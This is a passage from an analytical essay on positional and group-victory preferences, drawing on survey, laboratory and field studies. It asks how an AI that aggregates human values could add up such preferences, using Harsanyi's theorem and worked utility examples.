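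A third group of studies compares income with income rank. *Money and Happiness* (Boyce, Brown and Moore, 2010) reported that British people's life satisfaction followed the rank of their income more closely than its amount. The two are hard to tell apart within one country, because people with higher incomes also have higher ranks. *Social status and the relationship between income rank and well-being* (Quispe-Torreblanca, De Neve and Brown, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.97 between them within countries. To separate them, the researchers pooled more than 90,000 people from 109 countries. This lowered the correlation to 0.50, because someone with an average income in a rich country can earn more than someone near the top in a poor one.

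A person's rank here is the share of other people in the country who earn less, so it runs from 0 to 1. Moving from the bottom to the top was associated with a rise of 0.97 points in life evaluation on a scale from 0 to 10, about twice the difference associated with a college degree. When the analysis included rank, absolute income had no statistically significant association with life evaluation.

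The same data suggest that rank is not all that matters. If it were, an aggregator could not raise average happiness by changing incomes, because the average rank in any country is always one half. People in the richest quarter of countries rated their lives about two points higher than people in the poorest quarter, which is twice the gain from moving from the bottom to the top of a country's income ranking. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues control for health spending, urbanisation and other national conditions, which include much of what a rich country's money buys. When they drop those controls, absolute income matters again, so their result is better evidence that rank matters than that money doesn't. The result also depends on how income is measured. When they adjusted household income for the number of people sharing it, rank was no longer significantly associated with wellbeing. They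 suggest that people compare unadjusted incomes because those are the ones they see and talk about.

The researchers also tested whether the size of the gaps between incomes matters, or only the number of people above and below. The count alone fitted best in 79 of 88 countries in the latest survey. In Freer and colleagues' laboratory study, by contrast, people responded to the gaps. The laboratory evidence seems more informative about what people want, because participants could see each peer's spending and paid to change the comparison. Few people know their exact place in the national distribution, and the survey data can't show that rank causes happiness, since happier people may go on to earn more.

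The association with rank also varies widely between countries. It falls from 1.69 points to 0.34 between the countries with the lowest and highest civic engagement, as measured by volunteering and helping others, and rises from 0.61 to 1.86 between the least and most materialistic countries. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues examined more than thirty national characteristics, so some would probably stand out by chance, but they found a similar though smaller difference between more and less engaged individuals. If the link is causal, a society could make low rank less painful without changing anyone's rank.

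### Paying to make others poorer

In *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (2001), Daniel Zizzo and Andrew Oswald ran an experiment with real money in which players could give up some of their own to destroy some of one another's. Most players did so, and richer players lost more.

Later experimenters simplified the design into the "joy of destruction" game. In a version that the online magazine Edge describes in *Antisocial Preferences*, two players receive $10 each, and either can pay $1 to destroy $5 of the other's money. A player who does this ends up with $9 and leaves the other with $5, if the other player does nothing. On the first formula above, with the other player's money in place of the average, the player who destroys money loses 1 and gains 5δ, so anyone with a degree of positionality above 0.2 should do it. If the hypothetical surveys are right, enough people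 are above that threshold that destroying money should be common.

Burning a partner's money was fairly common among herders in southern Namibia in a game of this kind run by Sebastian Prediger and colleagues. About 40 per cent of those from poor rangeland did it, compared with about 23 per cent of those from better land. Edge attributes the difference to scarcity, which makes a rival's loss more useful. This is plausible, but people who live on poor and good land may differ in other ways. Players may also burn money because they expect their partner to do the same, or because being offered the option encourages them to try it.

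Money burning therefore shows that many people will act on spite, a willingness to give something up to make someone else worse off, when it costs them little and the victim is a stranger. It doesn't show that they want to be ahead. Zizzo and Oswald noticed that many burners, especially those the game had disadvantaged, seemed to care whether the others deserved their money. A player who burns someone else's undeserved windfall may be enforcing a rule they would accept for themselves.

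### Envy or fairness?

The same doubt applies to the questions about imaginary societies. In the German question, the two incomes differ by €1,000 if the respondent chooses the smaller amount and by €2,000 if the respondent chooses the larger. The positional option also has the smaller gap in the Costa Rican and American income questions. A person who dislikes large gaps, whether they are ahead or behind, would choose the same option as a person who wants to come first.

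The difference matters because a wish for smaller gaps isn't indexical, and everyone who holds it can have it satisfied at once. Researchers can separate the two motives by adding the option of a society in which everyone gets the same, as Macko (2025) did in *Greed and Social Preferences* with 137 participants and 11 goods. Greedier people leaned more towards whatever gave them the greatest personal advantage, absolute or relative. This suggests that at least part of the usual positional answer reflects a wish to be ahead, though the sample was small and the choices were hypothetical.

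Neither motive fully explains some people's behaviour. Ilyana Kuziemko and colleagues, whose work Edge also describes, found that people near the bottom of the income distribution may oppose redistribution because it could help those just below to overtake them. They would gain money from the policy and live in a more equal society, but they would risk coming last. They do not need to rank first, so an aggregator might satisfy many of them by making sure that being at the bottom is not humiliating, if humiliation is what they fear.

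### Reflection and very large gains

An AI that served people's considered wishes would need to know whether their concern with rank survives reflection. None of these researchers asked participants to think it over, hear the arguments on both sides and answer again. The reversal in Bottan and colleagues' results shows why this matters. People who say they would rather look poorer than they are may be hiding a wish to look rich, or they may have such a wish and sincerely reject it. Their answers look the same either way, but an aggregator should count the wish in the first case and perhaps ignore it in the second.

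It would also need to know how people trade rank against gains much larger than any in these studies. The societies in the Costa Rican income questions had average incomes that differed by a factor of 1.5, and the incomes in Bottan and colleagues' experiment ran from $10,000 to $60,000. Suppose an AI could make everyone else a hundred times richer, and consider someone who starts with the average income and has the average Costa Rican tastes. To be no worse off in their own judgment, this person would have to become 100^0.45, or about 8, times richer on the ratio formula with a degree of 0.45, but about 41 times richer on the first formula with a degree of 0.40. The answers differ fivefold, even though the two formulas describe the students' choices over small differences almost equally well. Someone with a degree above 1 on the ratio formula would have to become more than a hundred times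 richer.

Even these figures depend on the degree staying the same as people get richer. Alpizar and colleagues prove that the degree for income is a sum of the degrees for the things people buy, each weighted by the share of an extra unit of income spent on it. If people soon had all the insurance and holidays they wanted and spent further gains on houses, their degree for income would rise towards the higher figure for housing.

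## Wanting one's own group to win

A football supporter can want their team to win, and a citizen can want their country to lead the world, without expecting to gain money or personal standing from it. These preferences resemble the wish to come first oneself, except that one win can satisfy every member of the group. If a hundred people each want to be the richest among them, only one can succeed, but if they split into two equal teams and each want only their own team to win, fifty can.

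Group rivalry is harder to deal with in other ways. It usually involves few contestants, often just two, so a setback for the other side improves one's own side's position. Members may also make sacrifices for a victory that brings them nothing material, and dividing money more fairly won't satisfy people who want something other than money.

### Groups that mean nothing

The psychologist Henri Tajfel wanted to know how little it takes to make people favour their own group. As Otten (2016) recounts in *The Minimal Group Paradigm and its maximal impact*, he planned to start with meaningless groups and add features until people discriminated, but they did so even when the groups were meaningless.

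For *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour*, Tajfel, Billig and colleagues (1971) asked 48 Bristol schoolboys aged 14 and 15 whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. They then told each boy privately which painter's group he belonged to, though they had assigned the groups at random. Each boy divided money between other boys, knowing only their code numbers and groups, and couldn't give any to himself.

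The boys chose from lists of paired payments. In some lists, a bigger lead over the other group meant a smaller payment for their own. Otten gives the example of a choice of either 12 points for one's own group and 11 for the other, or 11 for one's own group and 9 for the other. The second option gives one's own group one point less but widens its lead from one point to two. If we treat each group as a single person, anyone who prefers that option has a degree of positionality above one half under the first formula in the previous section, because their group gives up 1 point to lower the other's total by 2.

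Fairness strongly influenced the boys' choices, but they still favoured their own group. In the experiments designed to separate their motives, the clearest influence was wanting their group to lead the other by as much as possible, even if their own group received less as a result.

Many later experiments have found the same favouritism. In *Minimal Group Effect*, Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas describe a 2025 study by Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup that found it in all 20 countries examined, though its strength varied. This isn't evidence that people everywhere want to win, because someone who simply wants more for their own group will also show favouritism, and only choices like 11 and 9 distinguish the two motives.

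Critics have also questioned what such choices mean. Participants may favour their group because they expect its other members to favour them in return, which would make the choice self-interested. They may also focus more on groups than they would elsewhere, because the experiment tells them almost nothing else about each other. The bias mostly disappears when people hand out punishments instead of rewards. A 2017 review by Pechar and Kranton, which Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues summarise, found that reminders of loyalty or competition strengthened the bias and reminders of equality weakened it. An aggregator that asked people about their groups would therefore get different answers depending on whether it had first mentioned loyalty, competition or equality.

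### Vladimir's choice

In an Eastern European fable, God offers a peasant called Vladimir anything he wants, on condition that his neighbour Ivan gets twice as much. Vladimir asks to lose one eye so that Ivan will lose both.

Sidanius, Haley and colleagues (2007), in *Vladimir's Choice and the Distribution of Social Resources*, looked for the same tendency in conflicts between real groups. They asked white undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, how the university should fund student organisations, some of them mostly white and others mostly minority. The 176 students who answered chose from seven options:

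| | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **White organisations ($ million)** | 19 | 17 | 15 | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| **Minority organisations ($ million)** | 25 | 21 | 17 | 13 | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| **Students choosing** | 11.4% | 6.8% | 10.2% | 55.7% | 6.8% | 4.5% | 4.5% |

Each step to the right costs the white organisations $2 million and the minority organisations $4 million, so the threshold is again 0.5. A student who followed the formula would choose $19 million for the white organisations and $25 million for the minority ones if their degree was below 0.5, or $7 million and $1 million if it was above. Few students chose either end of the table, and most chose $13 million for each. This suggests that they cared about equality in its own right, or that they didn't mind the minority groups gaining as long as their own group did not fall behind.

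About 16 per cent gave up money so that the white organisations would get more than the minority ones. Another 28 per cent let the minority organisations get more than the white ones so that both would receive more money, though some of them may have thought that the minority organisations deserved more.

Students were more likely to choose options towards the right if they thought one ethnic group's progress meant losses for another, or if they scored highly on social dominance orientation, which measures how much people favour a hierarchy of groups. How strongly they identified with their own ethnic group made no significant difference. This suggests that people can be attached to a group without wanting it to rank above others. However, the money was imaginary, and all the students came from one university and one ethnic group.

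### When the other country gains too

Mutz and Kim (2017), in *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences*, asked a nationally representative sample of 2,350 Americans a similar question. Each participant read about a trade policy and rated it on a four-point scale. In one version the United States gained jobs and its trading partner lost them, in another the reverse happened, and in the third both gained jobs.

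Participants strongly favoured their own country. Only 22 per cent supported a policy under which one American would lose a job and 1,000 people abroad would gain one. This preference is indexical but not positional, since someone can want Americans to do well without caring how foreigners do.

If people want their own group to win, their support for a policy should depend on how the partner country fares even when the American gain stays the same. On average it didn't, with mean support of 2.78 in one version and 2.74 in the other. But this average combined people below the median in social dominance orientation, who liked the policy better when both countries gained, with people above it, who liked it better when the partner lost. The half of the sample who had said months earlier that trade helps employment in one country and hurts it in the other also preferred the policy when the partner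 lost.

Members of this last group may not have wished the partner harm. Participants thought that the United States gained more when the partner lost jobs than when it gained them, even though the promised American gain was the same. Anyone who thinks a foreign gain requires an American loss has a reason to oppose it, even if they care only about American jobs. Donald Trump reasoned this way in a 2018 tweet quoted in *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War*, saying that when America is $100 billion "down" with a country, it should stop trading and "we win big". This counts the other country's sales as American losses and leaves out the goods Americans received in return.

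*Zero-sum thinking* is the belief that one party's gain is another's loss. Sahil Chinoy, Nathan Nunn and colleagues surveyed 20,400 US residents for *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of U.S. Political Differences* (2023). People who thought this way tended to support more redistribution and affirmative action, but also tighter limits on immigration, so the belief isn't confined to one political side. It was less common among people whose families had become better off over the generations, and more common among those whose ancestors had been enslaved. Some people may therefore have come to think this way because others really did prosper at their family's expense.

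A mistaken belief of this kind is much easier for an aggregator to handle than a wish to win. CEV, for instance, would use the preferences people would have if they knew more, and many objections to a trading partner's gains might then disappear. People who simply like their country to be ahead of others would still object. Mutz and Kim's results suggest there are many such people, because social dominance orientation was almost unrelated to zero-sum beliefs about trade and predicted people's answers separately.

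### Helping one's own side without harming the other

In most contests, helping one's own side also hurts the other, so it is hard to tell which effect people want. Nir Halevy, Gary Bornstein and Lilach Sagiv devised a game in 2008 to separate the two motives. Two groups of three play, and each player starts with ten tokens and earns 2 units of money for each token kept. A token put into the first pool gives 1 unit to each member of the player's own group. A token put into the second pool does the same and also takes 1 unit from each member of the other group.

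A token put into either pool costs the player 1 unit, net of the unit that comes back, and benefits the player's group by the same amount. A player who has already decided to contribute can therefore use the second pool to harm the other group at no extra cost, and even a slight wish to be ahead should lead them to do so. Yet players contributed almost exclusively to the first pool. When group members could talk before playing, they helped each other more but didn't do more harm. In an older version of the game that offers only the second pool, people do contribute to it, and an observer could easily mistake their loyalty to their own group for hostility toward the other.

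Groups formed in a laboratory have no history of conflict, so for *"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, Weisel and Böhm (2015) ran the game with football fans and supporters of political parties. Most players were still reluctant to harm the other group, except when the groups were divided on moral grounds. In another version, players could help their own group with or without helping the other group, and those from more hostile groups were less willing to help the other group.

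This fits the experiments with rewards and punishments, in which people withhold a benefit from outsiders more readily than they take something away from them. Both actions have the same effect on the gap between the groups, so people who cared only about the gap would treat them alike. The distinction could matter for an AI with large gains to distribute, because rivals who would never attack each other might still object to the other side getting its share.

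People may also be less reluctant to do harm when someone else carries it out. Halevy's players had to take the money themselves, whereas Sidanius's students and Mutz and Kim's participants only gave an opinion about what an institution should do. People who express a preference to an aggregator are also only giving an opinion.

### How much it hurts to lose

Football fans' desire for their team to win is a nearly pure example of a group-victory preference, since most fans gain nothing else from a win. *Is Football a Matter of Life and Death* (Dolton and MacKerron, 2018), a preliminary paper, measured how match results affect fans' happiness. It used data from Mappiness, a phone app that prompts people at random moments to rate their happiness from 0 to 100. The researchers counted users as supporters if they reported being at a match within 500 metres of a British football stadium on a match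 day, and inferred which team they supported. They then compared each supporter's ratings around matches with the same person's ratings at other times. The whole data set contained about 2.1 million responses from 32,201 people, most of whom were not identified as fans.

The table gives the change in happiness in the first hour after a match.

| | Win | Draw | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All supporters** | +3.9 | −3.2 | −7.8 |
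| **Not at the stadium** | +2.4 | −3.2 | −7.2 |
| **At the stadium** | +9.8 | −3.1 | −14.0 |
| **Bookmakers' odds favoured a win** | +3.1 | −4.1 | −10.0 |
| **Odds favoured a loss** | +7.0 | −1.9 | −6.3 |

In that hour a loss hurt twice as much as a win pleased. Dolton and MacKerron's figures for the first five hours add up to about 18 points lost after a defeat and 10 gained after a win, a ratio close to two, although they put the total effect of a loss at around four times that of a win. The figures for people at the stadium are less certain because they rest on fewer responses.

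Fans' happiness depends on their expectations as well as the result. Draws made fans unhappy even though neither team lost, and defeats were worst for fans whose team was expected to win. Many fans overrate their team, so they are disappointed in this way more often than the odds would suggest.

Some of these numbers may be too low, because the researchers assumed that anyone they saw at only one match supported the home team, which will sometimes have been wrong. Others may be too high for supporters in general, since people who go to matches probably care more than those who don't, and the app's users were younger and wealthier than the population. Measuring happiness over a few hours also leaves out much of what fans value. They keep following their teams despite the pain, perhaps for the company or because giving up on a losing side would feel like a betrayal.

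Loyalty to a group can make people refuse compensation for its losses. *Does It Pay to Bet on Your Favourite to Win?* (Kossuth, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2019) found that during the 2018 World Cup, England supporters were reluctant to bet against England, even though the bet would have paid them if the team lost. Those who refused were no happier for it after a win, and their happiness fell sharply after a loss. Judged by happiness, refusing was a mistake, but someone who would feel like a traitor for taking the money may not see it that way.

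### Why spite can pay for a team

Jessica Taylor argues that groups are more prone to spite than individuals. Suppose 100 people are competing for energy, and each can spend 1 unit of their own to destroy 10 units of someone else's. An attacker loses 1 unit, while the other 99 people lose only about a tenth of a unit each on average, so the attacker falls behind. If there are only two teams, the only rival loses all 10 units, so the team that attacks pulls ahead.

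The general condition is easy to work out. Suppose that N contestants each hold H, so each has a share of 1/N. One of them pays c to destroy d of a rival's holdings. The attacker's new share is

(H − c) ÷ (NH − c − d),

which is larger than 1/N only if N(H − c) > NH − c − d. Cancelling NH and rearranging gives

d > (N − 1)c.

Suppose each contestant starts with 100 units, and one gives up 1 unit (c = 1) to destroy 10 of its rivals' units (d = 10). Among 100 contestants, the attacker would need to destroy more than 99 units to increase its share, so its share falls from 1 per cent to 0.991 per cent. With only two contestants, it needs to destroy more than 1 unit, and its share rises from 50 to 52.4 per cent.

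The condition depends on the number of contestants, not on whether they are individuals or groups. Two people with no other rivals satisfy it, as in the money-burning games, and so do two armies. Groups are more prone to spite because large populations often split into two camps, while a single person in a large population rarely has only one rival.

A team also has to get its members to attack, a problem that a lone attacker doesn't have. Suppose that 100 people with 100 units each form two teams of fifty, and one member spends 1 unit to destroy 10 of the other team's units. The attacking team's share rises from 50 to about 50.05 per cent, but the share of the member who attacked falls from 1 per cent to 0.991. A selfish member would leave the attacking to others. One solution is to order members to attack, as the team Taylor imagines does. Another is for members to want their team to win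 so much that they'll accept a personal loss, which may help explain why armies and parties work hard to encourage that feeling. If both teams attack equally, though, their shares stay at 50 per cent and everyone is poorer.

Taylor concludes that collective values are more likely than individual ones to contain conflicts nobody can reconcile, and that we lose less by looking for human values in individuals than in institutions. The arithmetic supports the first conclusion. But looking to individuals doesn't solve the aggregator's problem, because individuals also want their groups to win. Someone who studied the fans in a stadium one at a time, and ignored the clubs as institutions, would still find half of them hoping for the opposite of what the other half wanted.

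### Fear of a rival's power

A country that falls behind has more to worry about than a disappointed football fan, since a stronger rival may attack it. Scholars of international relations argued for years about whether states care how much they gain or how much more they gain than others. Joseph Grieco, in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988), represented the second view with a formula:

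U = V − k(W − V),

where V is the state's own payoff, W is its partner's, and k is its sensitivity to the gap. Take the two settlements from the start of this report, one giving "us" 6 and "them" 8 and the other giving "us" 5 and "them" 3. The first is worth 6 − 2k and the second 5 + 2k, so a state with k above 1/4 will choose the second. Grieco expected k to be larger between old enemies than between allies, because an enemy is more likely to turn its gains into weapons.

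Duncan Snidal replied in 1991 that this matters much less when there are more than two states, because two states that make a deal both move ahead of everyone else. Taylor's arithmetic gives a simple version of the point if we replace losses with gains. Among N equal states, one that gains a while its partner gains b increases its share of the total as long as b is less than (N − 1)a. With two states, any deal that benefits the partner more reduces the state's share, but with ten, the partner can gain almost nine times as much before that happens. Snidal's argument is less reassuring when one rival matters far more than the others, as each superpower did to the other during the Cold War.

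Robert Powell, also in 1991, questioned whether k describes what states want. In Powell's model, states care only about their own welfare, but a state that gets ahead can later use its advantage to attack. States therefore act as if they cared about rank, but only when falling behind is dangerous. A state will refuse a deal that benefits its rival more if the losses from war are small enough to make fighting worthwhile, but the same state, with the same aims, will accept the deal if those losses are too large.

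On Powell's account, an aggregator could satisfy two frightened states by making attack impossible or ruinous, but this would not resolve the conflict between two states that each want to be first. An experiment on fighting between small groups supports the idea that fear causes much of the conflict between groups. People's aggression depended on whether they saw their own group as attacking or defending, and the two sides stopped fighting altogether when the researchers removed the threat from the other group.

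Governments that describe AI as a race rarely say which motive they have. The US government's AI plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, aims for global dominance. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued a military AI strategy that treats the field as a race won by speed, and moving too slowly as a bigger risk than imperfect alignment. China's government has aimed since 2017 to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, a position only one country can hold.

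Powell's model shows how such a race could start even if neither country took pride in being first. If a lead in AI might let one country disarm or coerce another with little loss to itself, each has reason to prevent the other from getting one. Dominance would then be a means to safety, and we could infer little about what either government ultimately wants from its talk of "winning" a "race". But leaders also answer to citizens, and in Mutz and Kim's experiment many Americans preferred a policy that hurt the other country even though it brought their own country no more jobs.

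One way to tell the motives apart would be to offer both governments parity, with inspections good enough for each to trust that the other wasn't secretly pulling ahead. A government that feared attack should welcome the offer, while one that wanted to lead would reject it or accept it only while it was behind.

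## What happens when such preferences are added up

When several people want to come first, somebody has to be disappointed. An aggregator could still ask how much each outcome matters to each person, add up the answers and choose the outcome with the largest total. The best-known argument for adding is in the economist John Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955).

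### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi measured preferences by the gambles people would accept. Ana's utility was 10 for being healthy and winning, 7 for being healthy and coming second, and 0 for being ill. The 7 means that coming second for certain is worth the same to her as a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of winning and a 30 per cent chance of illness. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had shown in the 1940s that such numbers exist for anyone whose choices among gambles are consistent in certain ways. One condition is that a person who prefers A to B, and B to C, also prefers A to C. The scale is arbitrary, as it is for temperature, so Ana's numbers would still describe the same preferences if they were all multiplied by 5 or if 100 were added to each.

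The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- Each person's preferences among gambles are consistent in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense.
- The aggregator's ranking of gambles is consistent in the same sense.
- If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, so is the aggregator.

It follows that the aggregator's utility function must be a weighted sum of everyone else's. Mongin (1994) gives the formula, which for n people is

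W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b.

The constant b does not affect the ranking. The assumptions so far allow negative weights, but Harsanyi later strengthened the third assumption in an essay reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982). The stronger version requires the aggregator to prefer A to B if at least one person does and nobody prefers B to A. The weights are then positive, and if the aggregator also treats everyone alike, they are equal.

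Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain where the addition comes from. Imagine that Ana and Ben are both ill, and compare two gambles. In one, a coin toss decides whether both get medicine or neither does. In the other, the coin decides which of them gets the only dose. Each has a one-half chance of treatment either way, so both are indifferent and the aggregator must be too. That requires

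W(both) + W(neither) = W(only Ana) + W(only Ben).

If we set W(neither) to zero, the value of treating both equals the value of treating only Ana plus the value of treating only Ben. Someone who values equality for its own sake may object that the gambles are not equally good, since in one of them Ana and Ben are sure to have the same outcome.

The proof requires an outcome in which both people get what they want. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk acknowledge that it assumes people's outcomes can be freely recombined, and they defend this by arguing that ethics may consider situations that are merely logically possible. The defence works for medicine but not for the race, because it isn't logically possible for Ana and Ben each to finish ahead of the other.

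Harsanyi's original version of the theorem still holds without this assumption, by a harder proof, but the weights are no longer unique. The race shows why. If winning is worth 1 and losing 0 to both runners, then u_Ben = 1 − u_Ana, and the weighted sum becomes

W = a·u_Ana + c·(1 − u_Ana) = (a − c)·u_Ana + c.

In a contest like this, only the difference between the two runners' weights affects the ranking. Weights of 2 and 1 produce the same choices as weights of 101 and 100, and equal weights, however large, produce the same choices as weights of zero.

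### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi had already offered a different argument for adding in 1953. A millionaire who prefers capitalism because it made him rich is expressing a personal preference, not a moral judgement. To make a moral judgement, he should choose between social systems as if he had an equal chance of occupying each position in them, with the tastes of whoever occupies it. A consistent chooser would then pick the system with the highest expected utility, which is the average of everyone's utilities:

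(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) ÷ n.

While the number of people stays the same, the average and the sum always favour the same outcome.

Charles and Francis both want "that I hold Milan", but "I" refers to a different king in each case, so their utility functions conflict. The imaginary observer averages the two. An outcome where either king holds Milan scores one half, and one where the Sforza family holds it scores zero. This produces a single ranking, but the two kings are tied, so it doesn't settle which of them should hold Milan, the question they most wanted decided.

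Adding or averaging preferences also requires a common unit. Ana's choices between gambles show how much she values winning compared with her own health, but not compared with how much Ben values winning. *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Harsanyi, 2008) argues that people make such comparisons all the time, for instance when deciding which friend would most enjoy a spare concert ticket, by imagining that they have the other person's tastes and background. Harsanyi concedes that this may fail when someone claims to love an obscure kind of abstract art that the observer doesn't enjoy. People who don't care about status may likewise struggle to imagine how much it matters to those who do.

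Harsanyi's critics also worry that utilities derived from gambles may not measure how well off people are, so their sum may not measure total welfare. Weymark (2013), in *Harsanyi, John C.*, traces this worry to the economist Amartya Sen. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves replies that "well-being" had no exact numerical meaning before decision theory, and that Harsanyi was entitled to give it one. The dispute makes little difference to the examples that follow, because the arithmetic is the same whatever the numbers measure.

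### If everyone cares equally about rank

Ana, Ben and a third runner, Carla, care only about their places in a race. Each gets 3 points of utility for coming first, 2 for second and 1 for third. They can finish in six orders, and the total is 6 every time, so adding up their utilities gives the aggregator no reason to choose one order over another. The same is true if the points are 10, 1 and 0, since every total is then 11.

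The six orders also tie under rules that don't add up points. The philosopher John Rawls's maximin rule compares outcomes only by how well off the worst-off person is, and in every order someone comes last with 1 point. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's principle of impartiality holds that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. The six orders differ only in this way, so any rule that obeys the principle must rank them equally.

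This can help when people want other things too. If the three also value their health, total utility is their total health plus 6, whoever wins the race. The aggregator should then look after their health and can ignore the race.

Settling the race by lot has no advantage under Harsanyi's method, because every finishing order scores 6 and so the lottery scores 6 too. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a lottery can be better than handing one person the prize, because it gives the others a fair chance. This conflicts with Harsanyi's second assumption, under which a gamble can't be better than all of its possible results. Diamond's objection is hard to reject here, because a fair chance is the only thing the aggregator can offer everyone. Harsanyi could answer that if the runners care how the winner is chosen, their utilities should include this, and the sum will then favour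 the lottery, but fairness would then count only if the runners wanted it.

### If one person cares more

If Ana cares five times as much about her place as Ben and Carla do about theirs, she gets 15, 10 or 5 points.

| Ana's place | Ana's utility | Ben's and Carla's together | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15 | 3 | 18 |
| Second | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Third | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The sum puts Ana on top. With more people, it would order everyone by how badly they wanted a high rank, with those who cared least at the bottom.

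There is a case for putting Ana first. If she goes first and the other places are drawn by lot, then on average she gains 5 points and Ben and Carla each lose half a point, compared with drawing lots for every place. Harsanyi thought that society should give priority to intense desires, and that the risks people take are good evidence of intensity. His example was someone who risks their life to escape a government that has barred them from university.

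A craving for rank seems to have a weaker claim to such priority than a desire for education. In their introduction to the same volume, Sen and Williams distinguish between desire as a condition for something to matter at all and desire as a measure of how much it matters. Someone who accepts only the condition can agree that Ana's wish deserves consideration without agreeing that it deserves five times as much as Ben's. Sen and Williams also object that adding utilities treats people like petrol tanks in a study of national fuel consumption, since only the total counts.

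Even someone who thinks intensity should decide needs a way to measure it. If the aggregator asks, Ben can claim to care six times as much as he does. His first place would then appear to be worth 18 points, and he would overtake Ana until she raised her own claim. Scarce medicine also gives people a reason to exaggerate, but that reason disappears once there is enough for everyone. Ben's reason would remain however much the supply increased, because he wants to rank first.

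The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes a theorem about dishonest voting that Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s. If a voting rule accepts every possible set of rankings, always picks a single winner and can pick at least three different options, then either one voter always gets their way or a voter can sometimes gain by submitting a false ranking. The race is a special case because the aggregator already knows that each runner prefers first place to second and second to third, so lying about one's ranking would be pointless. Runners can lie only about how strong their preferences are. The aggregator could prevent this by ignoring what they say about intensity, but then the six finishing orders would be tied again.

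### Rescaling everyone to the same range

A natural remedy is to rescale everyone's utilities so that each person's worst outcome counts as 0 and their best as 1. Ana's 15, 10 and 5 become 1, ½ and 0, as do Ben's and Carla's 3, 2 and 1. Multiplying all one's numbers by six then has no effect. But the aggregator is again unable to choose between the orders, and if Ana does care more, rescaling has discarded a real difference.

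The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a similar objection by the philosopher Daniel Hausman. If we compare people by how close they are to their own best outcome, someone happy with cheap food and someone happy only with caviar count as equally well off when each is eating their favourite meal. This isn't obviously fair. Someone content with a modest place in life and someone content only with the highest one would raise the same problem.

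Rescaling also makes the result depend on which outcomes the aggregator lists. Suppose that health is worth 9 points to Ana and winning 1, while Ben says that he cares only about winning, which he values at 1. Both will be healthy whoever wins. If the list contains only "Ana wins" and "Ben wins", each person has a range of 1, and the two outcomes tie. Now add an outcome in which Ana is ill and loses. Her range grows from 1 to 10, so after rescaling, winning is worth only 0.1 to her but still 1 to Ben. The totals are now 1.9 if Ben wins and 1 if Ana does, so adding an outcome that nobody would choose has broken the tie in Ben's favor.

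Ana loses because she also cares a lot about something other than rank. Rescaling over a broad list of outcomes therefore favours people who care about little besides rank, and it gives others a reason to claim that they do too. When there is plenty of medicine, Ben risks nothing by saying that he doesn't value his health.

### If people care about relative income

Rank is a fixed stock, but income can grow. In the simpler formula from the surveys, a person's utility is their own income minus δ times the average, where δ is the degree of positionality. If total income is X and there are n people, the average is X/n, and adding everyone's utilities gives

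X − n·δ·(X/n) = (1 − δ)X.

The table applies this to three people who earn 10, 20 and 30.

| δ | Total utility | After all incomes double |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 120 |
| 0.4 | 36 | 72 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | −12 | −24 |

When δ is below 1, growth still has value, though less than it would if people ignored each other's incomes. At exactly 1 it has no value, and above 1 it does harm. An aggregator that took the last row literally would rank zero income for everyone as the best outcome, so the formula is unsuitable for people who need money for food.

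The discount comes from a *positional externality*, the loss that one person's rise imposes on the people they get ahead of. In a town of 100 people with δ at 0.4, a raise of 100 for Ana lifts the average by 1, so each of the other 99 people loses 0.4, or 39.6 in total. Ana gains 99.6 rather than 100 because she too compares herself with the higher average. The town as a whole therefore gains 60.

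If people differ in how much they care about relative income, the total depends on the average of their δs. The average among the Costa Rican students was 0.40, so growth would still raise their total utility, but only by 60 per cent as much as if none of them cared about relative income. Under the ratio formula, growth also stops raising total utility when the degree reaches 1, but the discount below that point is different. If everyone had the students' average degree on that formula, 0.45, and all incomes rose a hundredfold, total utility would rise by a factor of 100^0.55, or about 13, instead of 100.

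Some people may oppose a change even when it raises the total. With δ at 0.4, a person who earns less than 40 per cent of the average is worse off by their own standards when all incomes double. Someone who earns 6 in a society with an average income of 20 goes from −2 to −4. With δ at 1.2, the richest of the three people in the table gains from doubling and the other two lose. To get unanimous support for growth, an aggregator would have to direct more of it to the people at the bottom.

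### If two groups each want to win

Suppose 60 people in a town support one team and 40 support the other. Each supporter gets 1 point if their team wins, −1 if it loses and 0 if the teams never play.

| | Losing hurts as much as winning pleases | Losing hurts twice as much |
|---|---|---|
| **The 60 win** | 60 − 40 = 20 | 60 − 80 = −20 |
| **The 40 win** | 40 − 60 = −20 | 40 − 120 = −80 |
| **No contest** | 0 | 0 |

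When the feelings are equally strong, the aggregator should let the majority win every time. Over ten contests, ten majority victories score 200, while six majority victories and four minority victories score only 40. The minority would never win unless its members cared more than one and a half times as much as the majority. Its leaders would then have a reason to make members care more, as well as to recruit new ones.

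Letting the majority win is better than holding no contest only if the ratio of the majority to the minority is greater than the ratio of the pain of losing to the pleasure of winning. If losing hurts twice as much as winning pleases, it's better to hold no contest when 60 people would win and 40 would lose, because the ratio is only 1.5. The majority would have to be more than two-thirds.

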